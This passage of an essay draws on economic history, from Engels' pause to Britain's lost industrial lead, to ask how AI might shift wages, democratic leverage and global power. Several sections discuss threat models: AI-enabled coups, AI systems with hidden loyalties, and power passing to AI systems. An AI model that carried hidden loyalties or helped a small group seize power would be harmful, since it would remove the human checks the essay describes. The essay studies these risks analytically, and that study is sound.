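If Clark is right, there was no pause. Crafts accepts that living standards lagged, but he denies that workers' share of national income fell. The price of British cotton goods was dropping quickly while the cost of living was not, so wages kept up with output when measured against the prices of what Britain produced, even though they bought workers little more. Crafts estimates that labour's share rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen's data show a fall to 44 per cent. Profits still grew from 17 to 31 per cent of national income between 1770 and 1860, but mainly at the expense of land rents, which fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent.

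On these figures, early industrialisation mostly moved income from landowners to manufacturers. The pause probably happened, since the cost of living is what mattered to a family, but it was milder than Allen's figures suggest.

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again by 1830, according to figures that Crafts cites. Automation first raised demand for their work, because spinning machines made yarn cheap while weaving was still done by hand, and then destroyed that demand when the power loom took over the weaving.

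### What brought the pause to an end

Wages began to catch up in the 1840s, when almost no working-class men could vote. Parliament gave large numbers of them the vote only in 1867 and gave unions a secure legal footing only in 1871, and most workers still did not belong to a union in 1900. Votes and unions therefore cannot have started the recovery, though they may have kept it going.

Rising demand for labour better explains how industrial wealth began to spread. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), which restates the argument of their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson stress the role of new tasks. From the 1830s railways needed drivers, clerks and engineers, and new kinds of work became common after about 1850. Allen says cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate also raised real wages, though he thinks they mattered less than investment.

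Politics did more for working conditions. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and sent inspectors to enforce this, and an act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Hardly any workers could vote when Parliament passed these laws, but some landowning members were happy to restrain manufacturers. Divisions within an elite can thus help people who have little power. The conflict between the American government and Anthropic in June 2026 shows that today's elites are divided too, although that dispute was not about workers.

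Antitrust law came later and addressed a different problem, monopoly. The US Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and the government used it to break up Standard Oil in 1911. The law could divide a company among its shareholders, but it gave workers no share. American courts also applied it to unions, treating some strikes and boycotts as illegal restraints of trade. Antitrust action against AI companies might similarly create more competitors without giving anyone outside them more income or influence.

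### Was the direction of technology a choice?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. An employer bases pay on what one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product. Suppose ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day, and a machine then lets two people make 200. Output per worker rises from 10 metres to 100, but if a third person would add nothing, the owner has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one. Wages are more likely to rise if the technology also creates new work, or if cheaper cloth leads other industries to hire.

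Even then, workers need enough power to claim a share. In early industrial Britain the government suppressed unions, yet did nothing when factory owners agreed not to hire people who had left other mills. The choice of machine also affected workers' power. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to Parliament that the rich held the patented machines, while the jenny, a small spinning machine that fitted in a cottage, was "in the Hands of the Poor". The larger machines went into factories, where the owner decided who could use them and on what terms. Dillow (2026), in *Marx on AI*, notes that employers have sometimes bought expensive machinery to break a union.

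The argument is convincing about control of the workplace, but it makes the choice of technology sound freer than it was. By the mid-1820s a power loom could be seven and a half times as productive as a handloom. A mill owner who refused to install power looms would soon have lost customers to competitors who used them. The realistic political choices were about working hours, workers' right to organise, and taxes on profits.

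AI developers may have more freedom, because the same model can either do a job or help a person do it. Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' Pause Recur?", 2026) argues that the outcome depends largely on which use they choose. Capital could become plentiful faster than it did in Allen's Britain, since modern financial markets raise money quickly. But machines and labour complemented each other then, so more machines eventually made workers more valuable. If companies use AI mainly to do existing work more cheaply, investment could continue for decades without making workers more valuable.

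### Why rulers gave people the vote

Western elites extended the vote even though the new voters were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did so because they feared revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but they would still have held all the power and could have stopped paying once the threat passed. People who expected this would not have trusted the offer. The vote was more credible because it let them set future taxes themselves.

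Their model makes the comparison exact. Let D be what a poor person gains from redistribution in one year, q the chance in any later year that the poor can threaten a revolution, and β the value of a pound next year compared with a pound now. The elite pays only when it feels threatened, so

value of the elite's promise = D + βqD/(1 − β)

value of the vote = D/(1 − β)

Suppose D is £1 and β is 0.95, which makes the vote worth £20. If a threat is possible in only one year out of ten, the promise is worth £2.90. People who could gain £10 by revolting will reject the promise and accept the vote. But if they can threaten the elite in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth £16.20, and the elite can keep its power by paying. Well-organised workers may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party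 and an early welfare state, did not become a full democracy until 1919.

Some British evidence fits well with the view that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights, which in turn led to redistribution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came a year before the next extension of the vote, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient for incomes, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person receives all the income, fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

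The 1832 reform fits less well, because it left Britain with 813,000 voters and about 23 million people who could not vote, so the poor still could not set taxes. Grey seems to have been winning over the middle classes before they could join a wider revolt. Party rivalry is another possible motive. Benjamin Disraeli, who steered the 1867 reform through Parliament, may have hoped that grateful new voters would support the Conservatives. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that most of the new voters lived in towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and that the party lost the next election.

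They are also too quick to connect votes with equality. Britain's taxes in 1927 partly reflected the cost of the First World War. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that democracy does not reduce inequality everywhere, and that inequality may even rise after democratisation where land ownership is very unequal. Voters can demand a share of wealth, but they may not do so or may not succeed.

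### From *Rerum Novarum* to the minimum wage

Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, about half a century after British wages had begun to catch up, so it cannot have ended Engels' pause. Its influence is easier to find in later campaigns for minimum wages and worker ownership, though the evidence is much stronger for some campaigns than for others.

The work of the American priest John A. Ryan is the clearest example of how Leo XIII's encyclical influenced legislation. He based his book *A Living Wage* (1906) on its argument that a wage must support the worker, helped to draft Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913, and wrote the programme of social reform that a committee of American bishops issued in 1919. The encyclical's influence on the Minnesota law is therefore well documented, but the law might have passed without it. Massachusetts had passed a minimum wage law a year earlier,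 and many reformers with no connection to the Church wanted the same thing.

The evidence that Leo XIII's encyclical had an influence is weaker for Australia's Harvester judgment of 1907. A manufacturer of harvesting machines could avoid a tax if it paid "fair and reasonable" wages, and the judge H. B. Higgins had to decide what that meant. He set a minimum of seven shillings a day for an unskilled man, based on what a worker's family needed instead of what the market would pay. His reasoning resembles Leo XIII's, and his phrase "frugal comfort" recalls the encyclical's "frugal" wage-earner. Catholic leaders had also publicised the encyclical in Australia. But Higgins, a Protestant minister's son, did not cite it in the judgment. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since the colony of Victoria had set up boards to fix wages in 1896, and large strikes in the early 1890s had already persuaded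 many Australians that the state should settle pay disputes.

Mondragon, a group of worker-owned companies in Spain's Basque Country, began with the teaching of another priest, José María Arizmendiarrieta. He taught Catholic social doctrine there and founded a technical school in 1943, and former students opened the first cooperative factory in 1956. He clearly drew on the Church's teaching, although the idea that workers should share in running a firm is closer to Pius XI than to Leo XIII. Mondragon's workers owned the business from the start, so they did not have to win concessions from an employer. Ryan and Higgins relied on laws that made employers pay more, and such laws do little for people whom no employer wants to hire.

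### If owners and rulers no longer need people

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he changed his mind, probably because of what was happening to the handloom weavers. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson quote this as a warning about AI, and others have extended the warning from wages to political power.

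Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Like Binder, they point to rulers' need for taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers had reasons to extend political rights and fund schools, because an army fights better if its soldiers have something to fight for, and a modern economy needs people who can read. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter more.

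AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on workers and soldiers without anyone planning it. A company replaces staff because its competitors do, and a government automates its army because its rivals might. Companies that profit from the change can then lobby for laws that speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because officials would rely on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. They also think power might pass from people to the AI systems, even if those systems never rebel.

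In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if income comes from AI instead of people's work, companies and governments will have less incentive to spend money on education, health or anything else that makes people productive. The name comes from the resource curse, the problem behind Binder's comparison with petrostates. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first, then automate increasingly senior ones. They propose protecting society against AI disasters without centralising control, spreading AI that makes people more useful, and strengthening democratic institutions.

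The comparison with oil is useful, but it does not show that the outcome is inevitable. Many oil states had weak institutions before anyone found oil there, so oil may not be the only cause of their political problems. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. But Norway still needed its people's labour and taxes, and no country has yet tested whether democracy survives when the government needs neither.

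A simple example shows how much a strike's power depends on the work that strikers can stop. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 a month, and workers demand better terms that would cost owners 36 over the next year. If s is the share of output that a strike can halt, Y is monthly output and T is the length of the strike in months, then

loss from the strike = s × Y × T

This example assumes, for simplicity, that owners bear the whole loss and save nothing on wages during the strike. If the strike can halt 60 per cent of output, one month costs the owners 60, and they would do better to accept. If it can halt only 5 per cent, a month costs them 5. The workers would then have to stay out for more than seven months before refusing cost the owners more than agreeing, and few families can go that long without pay.

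Strikers' power depends on the share of output they can stop, which may be much larger than the share they produce. If a few thousand technicians keep the power on in every data centre, they might halt most of the economy by walking out. Jones's weak links would then give these workers more power than factory hands ever had. But they might use it only for themselves, and owners would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next. Nineteenth-century unions of miners or railwaymen had similar leverage, but their members belonged to a much larger class of workers whom employers also needed.

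In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite makes concessions because the poor can sometimes threaten to overthrow it. If automated police could always prevent an uprising, the elite would not need to offer the poor money or the right to vote. Their explanation of why democracy spread is therefore also a reason to worry about its future, but only if an elite controls the police without answering to voters.

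### Whether votes and organisation would be enough

People have gained political rights without being able to threaten a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that British women did, and attribute their right to vote mostly to changing social values. Retired people cannot strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because pensioners vote. But most of today's workers expect to retire, so they too support pensions out of self-interest. People supported by AI's profits might have no similar group of productive workers on their side.

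Votes are also only useful while people can keep them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that an elite cannot take the vote back, but their own history includes France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, withdrew the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the following year. Established parties, courts and habits make it much harder to take the vote away in an old democracy. These protections still depend on officials, judges and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders, so a country might protect its elections by keeping people in some of those jobs even if AI could do them more cheaply.

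Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people almost as onlookers who would lose their influence without much of a fight. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects countries to differ because, for example, the European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States.

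Resistance could change the outcome, but organising well doesn't guarantee leverage. The machine-breakers were determined, and the power loom still replaced the weavers. Professionals threatened by AI have some leverage in 2026 because most of their employers still need them. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests they would do better to bargain for lasting gains, such as shares in the company, seats on its board or a change in the law, than for a pay rise that employers could withdraw once AI does the job. The British reforms similarly turned temporary unrest into permanent voting rights.

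People may also remain more necessary than these arguments assume. *How AI Threatens Capitalism and Encourages Socialism* (Judis, 2026) recalls a 1964 memorandum in which prominent American progressives predicted that computers would soon allow almost unlimited output with little human help. The prediction failed, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates. But it is weaker evidence about machines that might do nearly all tasks, because computers in 1964 could do only a narrow range of them.

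### Sharing gains through taxes and ownership

People who earn little can still live well if a government taxes the owners of AI and distributes the money. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then raises output to 500 but cuts the workers' share to 10 per cent, leaving workers with 50 and owners with 450. A 20 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise 90. If the government gave all of it to workers, they would have 140, more than twice what they started with, and the owners would still have 360, nine times as much as before.

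The result depends on growth. If output only doubled, workers would earn 20 and owners 180, and the same tax would bring workers up to 56, less than they had at the start. So if AI replaces people without making the economy much richer, sharing income becomes more expensive just as more people need it. Owners can also move some of their profits to lower-tax countries. And a country where people lose work to foreign AI may have few AI profits to tax, because the companies that own most of the world's AI compute are American.

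Tax-funded payments also leave people dependent on whoever controls the government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people are comfortable but have little influence over the economy. A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could prevent poverty in that future without giving anybody more power. Leo XIII preferred to make as many people as possible owners, which would go further because owners can have a say as well as an income.

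Ownership would need a different form from the worker cooperatives that succeeded at Mondragon, where each member has one vote. A cooperative that used AI for nearly everything would have few members, and only they would share its profits. Citizens could instead own shares through a public fund. Alaska has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982 from such a fund, built from oil revenue. In many years since 2016, politicians have paid less than the amount set by the original formula, usually because the state needed the money for its budget. A fund is therefore safer if people have a legal claim to its income that a government cannot easily reduce.

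A fund would also need voting shares to spread power as well as money. Under Anthropic's planned share structure, a citizens' fund could buy much of the company's public stock and receive much of any dividends, while the founders and the trust still made almost all the decisions.

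## Whether an early lead in AI could become permanent

Britain industrialised first, and no other country could match its factories for much of the nineteenth century, but it lost its lead. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of countries' shares of world manufacturing output, in per cent.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
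|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

On these figures, Britain passed China as the largest manufacturer only around 1860, and the United States had passed Britain by 1900. Fordham University publishes a different series, in which Britain's share falls from 31.8 per cent in 1870 to 14 per cent in 1913. The two series give different peaks for Britain's share, but in both it was falling well before the First World War.

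Industrial wealth helped Britain extend and hold a worldwide empire, and keep a navy that no rival seriously challenged for most of the century. The East India Company began taking Indian territory in 1757, before the main cotton machines existed, so industry did not create the empire. But the machines did great damage to Indian producers. *European Industry, 1700* (Broadberry, Fremdling and Solar, 2008) reports that wages were five or six times as high in Britain as in India. British firms therefore could not compete using Indian methods. They mechanised, and their cotton industry displaced India's as the main exporter. Historians still argue about how much of India's decline was due to machines and how much to colonial policy.

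Bairoch also estimated industrial output per person, setting Britain in 1900 at 100. In Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, his figure for Britain rises from 10 in 1750 to 115 in 1913, while India's falls from 7 to 2 and China's from 8 to 3. That gap lasted long after Britain lost its lead. Bénétrix finds that less industrialised countries tended to catch up between 1920 and 1990. Some never did, such as Mali, whose income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*.

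Britain lost first place to other industrial countries, but many of the countries furthest behind stayed far behind. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second divergence. This could happen even if the leading country changed every few decades.

### How Britain lost its lead

To keep its technology at home, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but many workers and machines left anyway. Prices probably protected Britain's lead better than these laws did. Broadberry and colleagues explain that labour was cheaper on the Continent, so a machine that saved labour might not pay for itself there. British engineers kept improving the machines until they were cheaper to use than the older methods at any wage, and continental firms then had to adopt them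 or rely on tariffs for protection.

The United States overtook Britain. *The decline and fall of Britain*, in Works in Progress, puts American labour productivity in industry at 50 per cent above Britain's already in 1870, and at twice Britain's by the eve of the First World War. Growth in British output per person fell from 2 per cent a year to just over 1 per cent after 1873, and to 0.84 per cent after 1899.

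Broadberry and Burhop (2007) find that British and German manufacturing were about equally productive from 1871 to 1938. Germany's industry grew larger than Britain's mainly because Germany had more people and a growing share of them worked in factories. A larger country can therefore overtake the leader without being better at using the technology.

### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

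The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's central claim in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), as summarised in Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), is that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology across many sectors, and that dominating a few leading industries matters less. Ding rejects the view of many scholars that a country's rise depends on dominating the newest industries.

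Ding's best cases are countries that led in invention but did not become the leading economy. Germany had the world's most admired chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the Americans applied basic chemical processes in more industries, and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through their factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and its economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s. Computers then spread more widely and quickly through the American economy than through Japan's, and America's lead grew again. Ding thinks the winners had a broad base of ordinary engineers. In early industrial Britain, many of these engineers learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

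This theory also suggests why leads end. Each new general-purpose technology gives other countries a chance to overtake the leader, whose schools and firms may have suited the last technology but be slow to adopt the next. For AI, the theory implies that a country gains more from accountants and engineers who use the technology well than from owning the best laboratory. When Airbnb adapts a Chinese model, for example, most of the benefit may go to the American economy. Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI, and he thinks its policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking abroad.

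In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that patent data can give early signs. David Kang offers the simpler explanation that Japan failed because it had too few people. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy, at about 65 per cent of America's, has further to go than Japan's did at its peak.

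Kang's point still holds despite the reply, because Japan would have had to become far more productive per person than the United States to overtake it, and China would not have to. Ding also has only three past industrial revolutions to study, too few to separate the effect of engineering skills from those of population, war and trade.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could spread by replicating itself. If AI could train staff and rebuild a firm's systems on its own, a country might not need the broad base of engineers that Ding's theory depends on.

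### The arithmetic of a growth gap

Britain fell behind partly because Americans and Germans did better with the technologies that came after steam. If AI did most research, the country with the best AI might be first with the next technologies too. An intelligence explosion could widen its lead before anyone else had time to respond. *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contends that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

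People usually imagine a country gaining such an advantage by force. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether it could do so by growing faster. Suppose a country starts with a share s₀ of world output and grows at a rate g, while everyone else grows at r. After t years its share s satisfies

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^t

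A country with a quarter of world output, roughly America's share today, would reach half in about 17 years if it grew by 10 per cent a year and the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent. Its output starts at one-third of everyone else's combined, and that ratio would rise by about 6.8 per cent a year until it had tripled. If the country grew by 30 per cent a year instead, it would reach half in about 5 years. Reaching 90 per cent would take about 50 years at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

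These growth rates are forecasts by people close to the industry. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world learns nothing from the leader throughout. The next table shows how many years the leader would need to reach half of world output under other assumptions.

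| What happens elsewhere | Leader grows 10% | Leader grows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Others stay at 3% | 17 | 5 |
| Others gain half of the leader's extra growth by copying | 34 | 10 |
| Leader gives up trade and loses half its output at the start | 27 | 8 |
| Others match the leader's growth after two years | never (stops at 28%) | never (stops at 35%) |

The leader's eventual share depends most on how long the others take to match its growth rate, and less on how fast AI makes an economy grow. A two-year head start at 30 per cent growth raises the leader's share from 25 to 35 per cent, where it stays once the others grow as fast. A five-year head start would raise it to just over half.

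Davidson's own argument does not need different countries to follow different paths. He expects growth to keep accelerating if output can buy more AI and robots, which then produce more output. On the simplest version of such a path, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size and k is the same constant for every country. If two economies do not trade and one starts at twice the size of the other, the smaller grows by only a third in the time the larger takes to double, and the ratio between them rises to three to one. When the larger reaches ten times its original size, the ratio is eleven to one.

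Trade changes this, because countries that trade grow together as one economy. If the United States stood alone with 25 per cent of world output, the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, the American share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent. But Britain began with a tiny share, and a country that already produces a quarter of world output has much less room for a similar rise.

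The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. They might hesitate to use that majority against other countries, because a majority within the bloc could later do the same to the remaining members. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, though recent tariff disputes among allies suggest it might not.

He thinks a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, but that this is unlikely. If a company bought $1 trillion of machines and buildings and they doubled every month, after nine months they would exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He expects doubling to take about a year, at least at first, so rivals would probably have years to catch up.

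### What copying and trade do to a lead

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training methods developed by American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with computing time, made similar systems easier to reproduce. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that better algorithms also help followers, since they reduce the computing power needed to build a given system.

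*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes copying in a model of a race between two countries. Put simply, if G is the gap in AI capability, d is how much more the leader's own research adds each month than the follower's, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, then

monthly change in the gap = d − δG

Suppose copying closes 5 per cent of the gap between the leading country and a follower each month. If the leader's research adds one point a month more than the follower's, the gap settles at 20 points, where copying also closes one point a month. Doubling the rate of copying would halve that gap. If both countries' research added the same amount, the gap would halve in about 14 months. A leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely if its research stays faster, but its lead keeps growing only if its advantage in speed does too. An intelligence explosion might make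 that advantage keep growing.

The leading country could try to stop the copying. The American government would then have to prevent its own companies from selling much of what they make, because buyers can study a robot or train a model on another model's answers. The country would give up income now for a larger share of world output later. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. He considers such an effort more likely from an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized power.

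A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that leaks would stop once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. This would stop some spying, but foreigners would still learn from whatever the leading country sold them. If it sold nothing, it would lose most of the economic benefit of being ahead.

Trade would also move production abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI can't make physical goods without them. American AI might teach workers in German factories to build better machines, and those machines would be in Germany. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price for this help, but if several companies competed, their German customers would probably keep much of the gain.

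The supply chain for AI crosses many borders. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to reproduce the machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands and, for now, much of what TSMC does in Taiwan. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could accept a temporary loss, even a large one, if it grew fast enough afterwards. His example assumes that every country loses two-thirds of its output, which leaves their shares unchanged. A country that depended more than others on imported chips would lose more, as in the third row of the table. It could reduce the loss by separating slowly, but that would give others more time to copy.

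Even a country that had outgrown the world might not stay ahead forever. If technology has limits, the leader will eventually reach them, and other countries can then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking most of the resources in space before then, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The argument is logically sound but very speculative, and other countries would have strong reasons to stop the leader while they still could.

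### Rulers who need fewer people

A government could fall behind other countries and still become impossible to remove at home. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that has become very hard to reverse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this.

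Their argument starts from a point that MacAskill and Moorhouse also make, that even dictators depend on people who might refuse to obey, whereas AI systems might obey whoever controlled them. The officials and officers who can now keep a leader from absolute power would then lose their leverage, and workers would lose leverage over their employers for a similar reason.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. That record is reassuring only if the reasons for it persist. One reason is probably that a coup needs many people to take part or stand aside. 80,000 Hours thinks independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems are a fairly promising safeguard. These checks would have to happen before a government relied on the systems, because someone who had already taken power could cancel them.

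The argument is stronger on how a group might take power than on why it would keep it forever. Dictatorships often weaken when the ruler grows old, when his allies quarrel over who comes next, or when the army will not fire on a crowd. AI might remove the last of these dangers and reduce the others, since a machine could go on enforcing a founder's orders after his death. But the people at the top could still quarrel, and somebody would have to decide who controlled the machines next. A regime that survived for several generations would be terrible for those who lived under it, even if it eventually fell.

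### Rivals who would not wait

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any mental work people can) is harder to get than supporters of a race to build it believe. Wars depend largely on having many weapons such as drones, which better AI cannot produce quickly while robotics lags behind. Overcoming another country's nuclear forces would probably take a very large lead. Other states would notice a country trying to make its lead permanent, and could attack or sabotage its AI projects while the lead was still developing. According to the paper, a well-resourced rival could plausibly halt work at a data centre almost at once.

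Deterrence of this kind makes a permanent lead less likely, but it is also dangerous. A country that expected to lose any future contest would have a reason to act early, perhaps with poor information about how far ahead its rival was. It might also misjudge the speed of change and act too late. Britain and the United States never faced this problem in the same form, because American industry took decades to overtake Britain's, which gave both governments time to adjust.

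### Would central control slow the leader down?

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, expects tight control to weaken whoever imposes it. He argues that nobody in a new field knows which ideas will work, so progress comes from many people trying different things. A central authority is good at improving what already exists but tends to cut off the search for alternatives. Frey (2025) draws on several cases from the computer age in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*.

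The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into space, but its planned electronics centre at Zelenograd could not keep up with Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japan's research went into improving production processes. But Japan lost ground when software became more important. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and the telephone company AT&T opened markets to newcomers that later built much of the internet economy.

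Frey sees the same danger in China and the United States, today's leading AI powers. In China, licences and credit increasingly go to politically reliable firms, and officials chase targets such as patent counts, which produces many worthless patents. DeepSeek did well without strong political connections, but he thinks the lack of them leaves firms like it vulnerable. In the United States, he worries about large companies that buy stakes in start-ups, lobby for favourable rules and stop staff from leaving for competitors.

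His historical evidence is more convincing than his evidence about AI. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning, while a leaner method scored more than 20 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 per cent on a harder version of the test, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. Large companies with enormous compute did find new methods, but they were competing fiercely at the time, so their success does not show that a monopoly would have done as well.

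AI might also make central control less likely to lead to stagnation. Soviet planners struggled partly because they could not know or try everything, whereas a laboratory with a million AI researchers could try many approaches at once. But if those researchers were all copies of one model, they might share the same blind spots, and they would all work on whatever their owner chose. A ruler who feared unwelcome discoveries might forbid the research.

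Even if Frey is right, slower innovation undermines a leader only if rivals can overtake it. The Soviet Union fell behind countries it did not control. A regime that governed a single country would face the same risk, and might have to give up some control to keep up. But a group that controlled the whole world could stagnate for centuries without a competitor to replace it. Frey's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that any group would gain such control than to expect its regime to collapse.

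## Whether people can recognise a turning point while living through it

If a group could make its power permanent, the years in which it had the chance would matter more than almost any others in history. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that we are living through such a period, which he called the "hinge of history", because humanity has gained powers it could use to destroy itself. Leo XIV's phrase "change of era" is a milder claim of the same kind. Anyone who makes such a claim has to judge events before knowing how they turn out, and people in many earlier centuries also thought their time was decisive.

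### Why a unique hinge is hard to believe in

*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues that people alive today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill defines influence as how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given sum directly instead of investing it for later. Influence therefore depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer might have had a chance to change the whole human future, but he would not count as influential if he had no way of knowing it. A century can therefore be a turning point even if nobody living in it had much influence in this sense.

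His main argument starts from the number of people still to come. Suppose there will be 100 trillion. Only a million people can be among the million most influential, so before anyone looks at the evidence, the chance that a given person is one of them is about 1 in 100 million. Evidence then changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

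Raising the probability of a claim from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A barely statistically significant result in a randomised trial gives a ratio of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. MacAskill thought the case for a hinge of history fell far short of the required ratio because it consisted of informal arguments about future technology that few outside critics had examined.

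MacAskill also finds it "fishy" to conclude that one's own lifetime is the decisive one. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Someone who believes they live at the decisive time should similarly suspect a mistake. The mistake could arise because present events are vivid, or because people who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right, since later dynasties kept rebuilding the unified empire, although the Qin dynasty itself collapsed about fifteen years after it unified China.

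MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and would have had little idea how to help people centuries later. If knowledge keeps growing, people in the future will use money better than anyone can now. Mogensen (2022) objects in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that earlier people shape the values and opportunities of everyone after them, so it is strange to call them less influential. MacAskill avoids this result only by counting much of that effect as investment, which he doesn't clearly distinguish from direct spending. The dispute matters to a donor deciding when to give, but much less to the question of turning points, because a century can change the course of history even if later donors spend more wisely.

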